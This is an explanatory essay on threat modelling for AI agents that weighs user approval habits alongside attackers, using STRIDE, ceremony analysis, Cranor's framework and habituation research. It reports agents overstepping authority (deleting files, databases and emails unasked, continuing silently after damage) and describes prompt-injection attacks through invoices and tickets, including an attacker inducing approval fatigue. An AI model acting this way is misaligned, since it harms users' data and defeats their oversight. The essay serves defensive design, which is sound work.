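# Threat modelling for AI agents that counts user behaviour alongside attacker behaviour

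## What is a threat model, and why does an AI agent's user belong in it?

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, what could harm it, and which safeguards its designers assume will work. Software teams write one early because a design flaw is easier to fix before the product is built. Attackers are traditionally the main source of harm in a threat model, but an AI agent's safety also depends to an unusual degree on its user. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a browser, email or payments. The user decides what the agent can access and, in many products, has to approve its riskier actions one at a time. Threat modelling that counts user behaviour treats what the user does in practice as part of the system and examines it as closely as what an attacker might do.

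### What goes into a threat model

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did enough.

The answers start with the assets, the things of value. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for developers, lists assets ranging from money and passwords to intangible goods such as customer trust. The team next draws a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves between people, programs and data stores, and marks the trust boundaries on it. A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a company's private network, and anything that crosses it may need checking. The team then identifies the adversary (who might attack, what they want and what they can do) and the safeguards,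 which prevent a harm, limit it or reveal it. Safeguards include password checks, backups and a person who reads a request before approving it.

To search for threats methodically, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six categories. They take each element of the diagram and ask whether any category applies to it. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs every category with the kind of control that answers it:

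| Category | Plain meaning | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication (proof of identity) |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity protection |
| Repudiation | Denying an action one took | Records that tie actions to users |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data one has no right to see | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Overloading or crashing a system | Availability |
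| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Authorisation |

Microsoft warns that STRIDE is no substitute for "thinking like an attacker". For agents, that advice doesn't cover the harm users cause by accident. If an agent deletes a folder because its owner worded a request loosely, the loss could perhaps be classed as tampering, but an engineer looking for attacks has no particular reason to consider it.

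### How an agent works, and how it goes wrong

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works. The language model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It responds with a tool call, which is a structured request for a single action, such as reading a file or running a command. A program called the harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. This loop can run for hundreds of rounds before the task finishes or the user stops it. On the user's own computer, the calls run with the user's privileges. Elsewhere, they use credentials the user has supplied, such as a login or an access token. The agent can therefore often delete or send whatever the user can.

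Before executing a call, the harness may show a permission prompt, which is a request for the user to allow or refuse that action. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that applications show the user what a call will send, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Neither recommendation is a requirement, and the second addresses two different problems, deliberate theft of data and accidental leaks.

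The malicious kind is usually prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. Conventional software treats untrusted input as data. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that a language model takes in instructions and outside content as a single stream, so it can treat text on a stranger's web page as an instruction. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) describes an incident involving the database service Supabase. A coding agent with elevated database access read a support ticket, treated the text as instructions, queried sensitive tables and returned secrets through the channel the ticket had come in on.

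Overreach is when an agent does more than the user asked for or authorised, whether or not an attacker is involved. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, with no attacker involved. Two of the files were rubbish, but another, an old backup, held the only copy of the passwords to a live system, and three of the agents destroyed it. Anthropic's engineering account of its coding agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, separates two causes of such losses. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy.

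People disagree about whether accidental damage or prompt injection deserves more worry. The programmer Simon Willison fears injection more, as he explains in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and found a wrong action by the model in 130 of them and prompt injection in 21. These counts are a poor guide to frequency because people post about a wiped drive, while the victim of a silent theft may never learn of it. Security researchers, rather than users, reported the cases in which the user stayed unaware.

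Controlled tests avoid that problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in several configurations, and agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Ordinary pressures in the task or its surroundings produced more overreach (23.5%) than malicious injections did (17.6%). The tasks were based on 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Not every violation did tangible harm, either. In one example, a user asked which emails could be deleted, and the agent deleted some promotions on its own. But the tests do show that agents often overreach even without an attacker.

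### The user's five jobs

Designers rely on the user to give the task, connect accounts and data, set permissions, approve actions, and notice and repair damage. Each of these steps can fail in a different way.

An agent relies on the wording of a task to judge where its authority ends. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks, unauthorised side effects occurred in 15.2% of runs and were most frequent when the request was ambiguous. The rate still averaged 8.4% on tasks that were unambiguous but had a trap in their structure. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to touch, the overreach rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on otherwise identical scenarios. They treat this mainly as a warning to benchmark builders, because an agent that checks its actions against a written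 list is no longer inferring the boundary for itself. Everyday users, however, rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it.

The accounts and data that a user connects to an agent limit how much can be lost. Tom's Hardware reported, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. Several participants in the privacy study *From Fragmentation to Integration* nonetheless suggested giving an agent broad access so that it could manage "everything". Taking access back may be harder than granting it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way inside one of them, Claude Cowork, to permanently withdraw access to a folder.

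Setting permissions means deciding in advance what the agent may do without asking. A standing rule can allow a whole class of actions, block it, or require the agent to ask first, and bypass mode turns off permission prompts altogether. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a drift in which permissions only ever expand, and cites as an example the July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database. In a smaller case, from reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user of the code editor Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

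Product documentation is clearest about the user's job of approving actions. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". In the product's manual mode, the user can approve an action once or allow it from then on, so a single click in the middle of a task may set a standing rule. The user may also have little information to judge by, since a command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes consent fatigue, more often called approval fatigue, in which frequent prompts wear down users' scrutiny until they approve mechanically. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

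Some products now use automatic review, in which a model or classifier allows or blocks each action in place of the user. The user still does the other jobs. Giving the agent its task arguably becomes more important, because Anthropic's classifier infers what the user has authorised from the user's messages.

Noticing and repairing damage comes last, and the agent helps least with it. In 68% of the harmful episodes where Zhong and colleagues could establish the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Most users (83%) noticed immediately, but 10% found out only later and 8% remained unaware. Among the losses whose recoverability was clear from the reports, 40% were wholly or partly permanent.

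### Three routes to the same loss

Suppose the office manager of a small firm runs an agent that can read her email and open the folder with the customer list. The firm wants to keep the list from reaching a stranger.

An attacker alone can cause this. Someone emails her an invoice with instructions hidden in it. The agent reads the invoice, a flaw in the harness lets the resulting command run without an approval prompt, and the list is sent out. More care on her part would have made no difference. Zhong and colleagues document flaws of this sort, in which attackers used the arguments of commands on a harness's approved list to write files and run their own code.

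It can happen through her mistake alone. She asks the agent to send the list to the firm's accountant, but she types the address from memory and gets one letter wrong. The agent follows her instruction and sends the list to that address.

Or the attack can succeed because of a habit. The same poisoned invoice arrives, but this time the harness works as designed and shows her a permission prompt with the stranger's address on it. She has approved forty harmless prompts that morning, and she approves this one. Two questions separate the cases:

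| Route | Would the list still leak with no attacker? | Would it still leak if she read and decided well? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker alone | No | Yes |
| User's mistake alone | Yes | No |
| Attack through a habit | No | No |

A threat model can most easily go wrong on an attack that works through a user's habit. An engineer would list the permission prompt as the safeguard against poisoned invoices and mark the threat as handled.

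A real incident can have more than one cause. The Supabase ticket was hostile, but the theft also needed the elevated access that somebody had set up beforehand. Overreach can also involve errors by both the agent and the user. If the manager had written only "the accountant" and the agent had picked the wrong contact, the agent would have made the first error and she would have made the second by letting it pass. Zhong and colleagues trace causes to the model in 168 of their 290 reports, to the harness in 218 and to the user in 105, counting many reports more than once. Their user category covers only the review of actions, chiefly people who had switched to approving everything automatically (80) and people facing prompts they could not interpret (31). It leaves out loose requests and connections that grant too much access, so 105 probably understates the user's part.

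### The well-meaning user

Unlike the office manager, some users want an agent to misbehave. A customer might turn a shop's service agent against the shop or its other customers, using it as a proxy for malicious acts, as Michael and Roesner warn. Engineers can model that user as an adversary, with the methods they already apply to attackers. This section is about the well-meaning user, who poses a different problem. Microsoft's guide gives examples of assumptions that a team should challenge, including that all authenticated users have benign intent. The manager's intent is benign on all three routes, but the list still leaks. She can mean well without paying attention or understanding the command in front of her.

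Microsoft also advises teams to model an AI system "as it truly operates", including how users actually interact with it. For agents, this implies that a safeguard that depends on a person is only as strong as that person's actual behaviour. This is close to a truism, but it becomes useful if behaviour falls far enough short of designers' assumptions to change which safeguards they should build, and if someone can measure the gap. A team that lists human approval as a safeguard is making an assumption about how often users review commands. That assumption needs testing, even when users have been told that reviewing commands is their responsibility.

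## How did security engineers model users before AI agents?

Security engineers relied on fallible people long before AI agents existed. Browsers left users to judge whether a website was genuine, and employers expected staff to memorise dozens of passwords. When these arrangements failed, some researchers began to analyse users as closely as software. Most of their methods still apply to an AI agent's permission prompts, which are similar to older security warnings.

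### The user as part of the protocol

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages between computers, such as the one that sets up an encrypted connection to a website. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol resists certain attacks, but their proofs usually leave out the people using the computers. In 2007 the security researcher Carl Ellison proposed analysing the "ceremony", meaning the protocols and the people who take part in them.

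In *Ceremony Analysis*, Radke, Boyd and colleagues explain that the analyst draws each person as a node in the diagram, alongside the computers, and treats nothing as happening outside the diagram. If a customer needs to know her bank's web address to stay safe, the diagram has to show how she learned it. The analyst can work out in advance how a software node will respond by reading its code, but has to learn how people behave by observing them. Ellison left open how to model that behaviour.

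One of his examples is a login over HTTPS, the protocol behind encrypted web pages. An attacker sends the user's computer a link that pairs a real server's name with the attacker's address. The browser displays only the name, so the user sees nothing wrong and clicks. Her computer opens an encrypted connection to the attacker, who opens another to the real server and relays the traffic, reading the login and password on the way. Both connections work as the protocol's designers intended, but the attack succeeds because the user had to decide whether to click without seeing the address.

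Radke and colleagues found a similar gap in Opera Mini, a browser for mobile phones. Opera's own servers decrypted every page to compress it, but the phone still displayed the padlock that other browsers reserve for connections nobody in the middle can read. Most participants in a study by the same team relied on the padlock when deciding whether to deal with a bank or an online shop.

An agent's permission prompt can fail in the same way. The analyst traces the path from a web page or an invoice, through the model and the harness, to the prompt on the user's screen, and checks which facts get lost at each step. For example, a prompt that shows the command `python3 setup.py` leaves out what the script contains.

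Radke and colleagues also predict that people will go through a security decision if that is the only way to reach their goal. A user who wants an agent to finish a task will therefore tend to click "allow" when refusing would leave the agent stuck. Some researchers have responded with forcing functions, which stop a user from continuing until a critical step is complete. For example, the office manager's harness might make her pick the recipient from her contacts instead of offering a button she can press without reading.

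The method's main weakness is that every context of use is a separate ceremony. Protocols that are safe together in one setting may be unsafe in another, so Radke and colleagues concede that the analysis will lag behind what users do. This is a serious limitation for agents because users can connect a new tool in minutes, and an analysis of an agent that reads email doesn't cover the same agent once it can make payments.

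### From a warning to an action

A ceremony diagram shows what reaches the user but gives little help with what happens next. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), Cranor addressed this gap with a checklist adapted from the science of warnings. Her first advice is to keep people out of security decisions whenever possible. For the decisions that remain, the designer traces a communication from when the system sends it to when the user acts.

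The communication may be a warning, a notice, a status indicator, training or a written policy. Delivery succeeds if the user notices it and pays attention for long enough. Processing means understanding it and knowing what to do about it. Application means remembering it later and recognising the situations it covers. Behaviour is the last stage, where a user who has decided correctly may still press the wrong button. The outcome also depends on who the user is, what they believe and want, and what they are capable of doing. Distractions can draw the user away from the message, and an attacker can block or distort it. Cranor doesn't claim that people go through these stages in strict order, and she deliberately leaves the relationships between them vague.

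The checklist is part of a four-step cycle:

1. **Task identification.** The designer lists every point at which security depends on a person.
2. **Task automation.** The designer looks for defaults or automatic checks that could replace some of those decisions, wholly or in part.
3. **Failure identification.** The designer applies the checklist to the decisions that remain, using evidence from user studies where it exists.
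4. **Failure mitigation.** The designer looks for ways to help people get those decisions right, and then repeats the cycle if too many failures remain.

Task identification is simple in the version of the poisoned invoice example where the harness shows the office manager a prompt with the stranger's address. The firm relies on her to recognise that the customer list shouldn't go to that address, and to refuse.

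The decision to automate a task depends on whether the user has expertise or information that lets her decide better than software could. The harness may not know whom the firm deals with, as she does, but it can compare an address with her contacts. It could therefore let routine messages to known contacts through and ask her only about messages to strangers.

If a prompt is still necessary, failure identification turns up a plausible weakness under every heading:

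| Component | Cranor's question, in short | What could go wrong at the manager's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Is this the right type of message? | The harness uses the same box for opening a file and for sending out the customer list |
| Environmental stimuli | What else competes for attention? | She is on the phone to a customer |
| Interference | Could anything distort the message? | The attacker has given the email a harmless subject line, which the prompt repeats |
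| Personal variables | What does the user know? | She has never heard of prompt injection |
| Intentions | Does the user believe the message and want to act on it? | All the earlier prompts were harmless, and refusing would hold up her work |
| Capabilities | Can the user do what the task requires? | She has no way to open the attachment from the prompt |
| Delivery | Does the user notice it and read it? | She clicks before her eyes reach the address |
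| Processing | Does the user understand it? | She takes the address for the supplier's billing system |
| Application | Can the user apply earlier training here? | Her phishing course covered emails that she opens, and the agent opened this one |
| Behaviour | Does the action succeed, and could an attacker predict it? | She means to refuse but hits "allow", or she approves everything just before lunch |

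The application row shows how permission prompts differ from older warnings. Cranor marked that stage "not applicable" when she analysed browser phishing warnings, which appear only when the browser suspects an attack. Many permission prompts appear whether or not anything is wrong. They interrupt the user as a warning does, but their content is closer to what Cranor calls a notice, which describes something and leaves the user to judge it. The manager therefore has to find any danger as well as respond to it.

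For failure mitigation, the designer could put the unfamiliar address at the top of the prompt and state that the request came from the invoice, not from her. The harness could also hold the email for a few minutes so that she can cancel it. If tests show that people still approve too often, the designer goes back to the automation step. Cranor points out that an automatic check may be more reliable than the person, even if it looked too crude on the first pass.

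The exercise produces a long list of possible failures but doesn't rank them. For example, Cranor includes habituation as a cause of failed delivery, but a designer needs measurements to know how much it matters. She left the question of whether the framework helps working engineers to future work. She thought traditional threat modelling might be better at finding the weaknesses an attacker would exploit.

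### Adding human factors to STRIDE

STRIDE-HF builds on STRIDE, a set of six attacker-focused threat categories that many security teams already use. *A human factor approach to threat modeling* (Ferro, Marrella and Catarci, 2021) combines these categories with the "Dirty Dozen", a list from aviation of twelve common factors behind human error, including fatigue, distraction, pressure and workplace norms. It matches each STRIDE category with the factors that could lead to that kind of threat, an example of the behaviour and a possible response.

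They link information disclosure, for instance, to complacency, distraction, norms, stress, pressure and a lack of assertiveness. Their example is colleagues who share a password to save time. Elevation of privilege can result from a lack of assertiveness alone, as when an employee opens a file to someone senior who has no right to see it. An analyst first studies how people work, through observation, interviews or surveys, and then uses the table to find the threats that a habit contributes to or the habits behind a threat.

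STRIDE-HF is appealing because a team can add it to a review it already does, but some of its pairings are debatable. Ferro and colleagues list accidentally deleted files under repudiation, which normally means denying an action. They list fatigue as a cause of tampering but not of information disclosure, so an engineer who followed the table literally would have to classify the manager's approval fatigue as complacency or distraction.

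Ferro and colleagues proposed STRIDE-HF as theory and call empirical validation the logical next step. They have built it into a training game in which players spot and classify risky behaviour in a virtual office, but they used the game to explore how the framework might work in practice, not to validate it. Their work therefore does not show whether a team using STRIDE-HF finds more problems than a team using ordinary STRIDE.

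Later catalogues of human factors are much larger. *MORPHEUS* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2025) draws on published studies to list 50 factors and map 302 interactions between them. It also collects 99 validated instruments that a team can use to measure the factors. It covers six threats, including phishing, malware downloads and misconfigured systems, but not the approval of an agent's actions. An engineer would still have to show that a trait linked to falling for phishing also predicts careless approvals.

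### Unsafe actions, whatever their cause

STPA-Sec is a security extension of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. Young and Leveson (2013) extended the method to security in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, shifting attention from the threat to the wider structure that let the system become vulnerable.

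The analysis works from the top down, starting with the losses the team wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The team then draws the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback they receive. Next, it examines how each command, or control action, could be unsafe. Someone may fail to give a needed command, give a harmful one, give the right one at the wrong time, or keep it in force too long. The team looks for causes last, and these can include an attacker, a software fault or a tired user.

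For the office manager's firm, the loss is a customer list in a stranger's hands, and the rule to enforce is that the list goes only to recipients the firm has approved. All three routes from the previous section break this rule:

- When the attacker acts alone, the harness runs a command that it should have stopped.
- When the manager mistypes the accountant's address, she gives a harmful instruction.
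- When she approves the forty-first prompt, she gives permission that she should have withheld.

The team can find all three without first deciding whether it is looking for an attack or an accident. A single fix, such as a mail server that refuses to send the list to unknown addresses, may cover them all. The method also suits standing rules. For example, a permission the manager granted for one afternoon's work and never withdrew is a control action that stayed in force too long.

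STPA-Sec is less helpful for explaining why the user would approve the email. The team can list "the user approves without reading" as a cause, but it needs knowledge of psychology from outside the method to judge whether that is rare or common.

### People as the thing to protect

Researchers use "human-centred threat modelling" to mean studying what particular people see as threats to themselves, not as a general name for all of these methods. In *SoK* (2025), Usman and Zappala define the practice from a review of 78 papers on groups such as migrant domestic workers, political activists and older adults. Only 22 of the papers were explicitly presented as threat modelling. Most of the researchers interviewed people about their concerns and how they protected themselves.

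The framework that Usman and Zappala draw from these papers has four components: the person's context, the threats they perceive, their protective strategies, and their reflections on what works and what stands in the way. The threats can involve physical, emotional, relational or financial harm. Participants are the experts on their own situation and the researcher works with them as a partner, whereas in an ordinary threat model the engineers are the experts on the system.

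This approach could reveal harms the firm would never think to name. The office manager might worry that her employer will use the agent's logs to monitor how she spends her day. The firm wants to protect its customer list, so it has no reason to include her privacy in its own threat model.

But interviews can't reveal an attack that the manager has never heard of, such as prompt injection. Usman and Zappala left out studies that identify threats by watching what users do, because those don't model threats from the user's perspective, but they accept that such studies matter for threats people don't perceive. A team should ask the manager what the agent might do to her, but it needs to observe her to find out whether she reads her prompts.

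### Does modelling the user blame the user?

Listing an honest person among the threats to a system can look like blaming them for its failures, and some of the literature is open to this criticism. Ferro and colleagues write of protecting users from "their own bad cybersecurity behaviour" and suggest stronger punishment for sharing passwords and access cards.

Usable security researchers have argued for decades against the view that users are careless and unmotivated. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, reported that many security departments held this view. They found that users did compromise password systems, sometimes knowingly, but often because of how the mechanisms worked and because users lacked knowledge. Adams and Sasse wanted security departments to talk to users more and design systems to suit them.

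*Human Factors Knowledge Area* (Sasse and Rashid, 2019) describes a conflict between production tasks, which people regard as their job, and enabling tasks such as security, which interrupt it. For example, some employees install software that jiggles the mouse so that the screen won't lock and demand a password again. Most people who must choose between security and productivity choose productivity, because their organisation does the same.

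The compliance budget describes how much of this interruption people will accept. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the benefits and drawbacks for themselves and those they perceived for the organisation. Sasse and Rashid add that people become more likely to bypass security demands as these accumulate over the day.

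Seventeen interviews can't show how large the budget is or when it runs out. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work. If the budget idea is right, a manager who deals with forty harmless prompts in a morning has less effort left for the forty-first.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, goes further and argues that users are being rational when they reject security advice. By his test, a piece of advice does more good than harm only if

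cost of following it < Δp × H

where Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. Suppose that an attack hits 1% of users a year and costs each victim ten hours. Averaged over all users, the loss is six minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes longer than that wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

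Herley then applied the test to phishing. He estimated that it cost Americans $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of the 180 million people online. A person on the minimum wage earns that in 2.6 minutes, which is hardly enough time each year to learn how to read web addresses. Banks also reimbursed most victims, so users had even less to gain from learning.

The same test works for permission prompts. If the manager sees forty a day and spends ten seconds on each, reading them takes about 24 hours over 220 working days. If a leak would take up 100 hours of her time, careful reading saves her time only if it cuts her yearly chance of a leak by more than 24 percentage points. These figures are invented, and they count only her own time. The customers on the list would suffer much of the harm from a leak, so skimming could be rational for her and still be bad overall. Herley concludes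 that the designers of security advice have treated users' time as if it had no value and need to offer more benefit for the effort, not that the advice is useless.

All this work shows that blaming users is usually a mistake, but it isn't evidence against modelling them. A designer who assumes the manager reads every prompt can blame her when she doesn't. If the designer has written down that people facing forty prompts will skim them, the failure was foreseeable and more of the responsibility falls on the design.

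Safety engineers already look for the underlying causes of human error. Sasse and Rashid borrow the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active failures, such as a wrong click, and latent failures, the conditions that led to it. In many regulated industries, organisations must investigate near misses and correct the underlying cause. Sasse and Rashid want the same for security. If the demands of the job led someone to skip a procedure, the organisation would have to resolve the conflict between the job and the procedure.

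Cranor's analysis of password policies illustrates the shift. She found that the most critical failure was one of capability, because people can't remember many strong passwords. Her main remedy was to reduce the number they need, for instance with a single login for several systems.

But this defence depends on what the team does with the model. Ferro and colleagues correctly trace password sharing to norms and pressure at work, and elsewhere they recommend managing workloads better, but their table still lists punishment as the response. The maker of an agent could likewise record that users skim prompts and still tell them they are responsible for reading each one. The objection about blame is sound when the only remedy for a predictable failure is to demand that users be more careful.

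### An attacker and a user together

The methods differ most on the case that ordinary threat models handle worst, an attack that works through a user's habit. The table compares what each can express about the poisoned invoice and the manager's forty-first approval:

| Method | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Security ceremony | How the attacker's text leads to the prompt on her screen, and which facts get lost on the way | Why she skims |
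| Cranor's framework | Why she approves, and how an attacker could distort the prompt or exploit a predictable response | What the attacker wants and how the attack reached the agent |
| STRIDE-HF | That distraction or complacency can contribute to a leak | The order of events and the interaction between attacker and user |
| STPA-Sec | That approving this email is unsafe, with hostile and innocent causes side by side | How likely she is to approve it |
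| Human-centred threat modelling | What she fears and how she protects herself | Attacks she doesn't know about |

A cleverer attacker would create the habit as well as exploit it. The instructions hidden in the invoice could make the agent request thirty harmless actions before the one that sends the list. Radke and colleagues note that their HTTPS ceremony has no time scale, so the thirty-first prompt looks the same as the first. Cranor covers both habituation and predictable behaviour, but her checklist covers only one communication at a time. STRIDE-HF treats fatigue as a workplace condition, and its table has no place to record an attacker who causes it.

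STPA-Sec probably handles this best, because a team can include the rate of prompts in the control structure and define a hazard in which prompts arrive faster than the manager can read them. But to set a limit, the team would need to know how quickly her scrutiny declines, which none of the five methods provides.

Human reliability analysis, an older technique from safety engineering, estimates how likely people are to make particular kinds of error under given conditions. But according to *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework*, human-factors methods rarely connect directly to system-level hazards or cyber threats. An engineer who wants to estimate the probability that the manager approves therefore has to combine an error rate from safety engineering with an attack path from security, then check that the rate still holds when someone is deliberately trying to raise it.

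## What did earlier security warnings show about why people click through?

An engineer who wants to predict the office manager's forty-first approval needs measurements of how people respond to repeated requests. Researchers collected many of these before agents existed, mostly from browser warnings and phone permissions. People heeded some warnings more than nine times in ten and clicked through others most of the time, so a single figure for how often users ignore warnings is of little use in a threat model.

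### Do people ignore browser warnings?

A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and a browser shows a certificate warning when it can't verify one. People often say that over 90% of users ignore these warnings, and some laboratory results do reach that level. In a 2009 experiment by Sunshine and colleagues, 90% of participants clicked through the warning on their bank's website in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. In Firefox 3, which had a different warning, only 55% did.

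Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, review these early experiments and explain why their click-through rates were probably too high. In a replication of the 2009 study, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

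Akhawe and Felt avoided these problems by measuring ordinary browsing. Firefox and Chrome collect usage data from people who agree to share it, and in the spring and early summer of 2013 the two researchers used this data to record 25.4 million warnings. They counted how often users continued to the website anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
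| Phishing (the site may be a fake) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The 90% claim is therefore wrong for both browsers. Even for Chrome's most common certificate error, an untrusted issuer, the clickthrough rate was 81.8%. The sample has flaws, since only about 1% of Firefox users shared their data and the Firefox certificate figure comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, shown to people testing a pre-release version. But Akhawe and Felt suspect that people who volunteer their data click through more readily than others, so the true rates would be even lower.

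Click-through rates differed between the browsers partly because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone heeds the warning on one site but visits another nine times, clicking through whenever she is warned. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although she behaved identically. Approval rates for agents have the same weakness, because a standing rule removes routine approvals from the count. Two products can therefore report different rates for equally careful users.

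Clicking through also wasn't always a mistake. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but a badly configured server can trigger a certificate warning with no attacker present. Sasse and Rashid put the false-alarm rate for certificate warnings at 50% or more, and expect people to start ignoring alarms when that rate reaches just 10%. Likewise, the high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts could reflect careless users, mostly harmless actions or both.

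Design also made a difference, though requiring extra clicks did little to stop people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet more people bypassed Chrome's. Among Firefox users who had made the first two clicks needed to get past a certificate warning, 84% made the third. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to people making one decision and then clicking as often as they have to. When Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning with visual cues that favoured the safe choice, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

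### A closer comparison: Android permissions

Most permission prompts are routine, which makes them more like the screen Android phones used to show before installing an app than like browser warnings. That screen listed what the app could access. It appeared for about 90% of apps, including harmless ones, and users could only accept the whole list or cancel.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in person. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers asked the observed group to find and install a coupon app while describing what they were doing, and deliberately didn't mention permissions. Of the 24 people with usable results, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew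 about it said they used to read it but had stopped.

Reading the permission list often didn't help. Survey respondents took a multiple-choice quiz on what three permissions allowed, and only 21% of their answers were completely right. Eight of the 302 respondents got all three right. Those who said they had looked at permissions did better, but averaged only 30%. The layout caused some of the confusion. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost a third of respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card.

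Felt and colleagues used the model of warnings from which Cranor developed her framework. Most participants failed at the model's early stages, attention and comprehension. About a fifth of the observed group noticed permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues hoped this minority could warn the rest, since nearly everyone read other users' reviews before installing. Users of AI agents lack this protection because each prompt concerns a single action in one person's session, which nobody else has reviewed.

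### Habituation

The people who stopped reading permissions may have habituated, meaning that they responded less to the signal the more often they saw it. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues observed habituation in brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning and kept falling after that. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes this result in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

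Several of the same researchers then followed people for longer. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain that the brain builds a mental model of a warning, unconsciously compares later warnings with it, and pays less attention if they match. The team scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. The average number of points their eyes rested on fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the last. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline.

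These participants were lying in a scanner and looking at 160 images of warnings a day, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They asked students to install and rank three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. They told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as permission to sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on the four before starting. The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, about a third of which included a forbidden permission.

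Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the refusal rate for forbidden permissions fell from 87% to 55%. Among students whose warnings looked different each time, sometimes with an animation, it fell from 87% to 76%. Varying the appearance therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

The statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted gives a rough idea of how quickly scrutiny fades. Leaving out the overnight recovery, the probability p that a student with the unchanging warning refused a forbidden permission was

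ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.08 − 0.027n

where n is the number of warnings the student had already seen. This gives 89% at the start and 54% after 71 warnings, about as many as a student saw in three weeks. If the same curve applied to the office manager, she would have a 73% chance of refusing a dangerous request after forty harmless ones. That is probably optimistic. She sees all forty in one morning, with no night's rest in between, and nobody has given her a list of what to refuse.

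In this experiment, the requested permissions changed from app to app even for the students whose warnings looked the same, and those students still stopped noticing the forbidden ones. If an agent harness shows a different command each time in an identical box, its users will probably stop noticing the commands they should reject. In an earlier online experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw a dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% immediately noticed the change.

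Because of habituation, users' scrutiny of agent prompts is likely to start declining within the first few prompts, whether or not anything dangerous has happened, and to recover somewhat after a break. Changing the prompt's appearance should slow the decline, but asking less often is more reliable because repetition is the cause.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without adequate checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people working with automated and decision support systems. It describes errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't point it out. Both experts and novices made these errors, and neither training nor instructions prevented them.

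Unlike habituation, this trust can affect even the first prompt. The manager may approve an email because the agent has handled her invoices well for months, even if she hasn't seen a prompt all week. Changing the colour of the box wouldn't help, because she has noticed the request and trusts the agent that made it.

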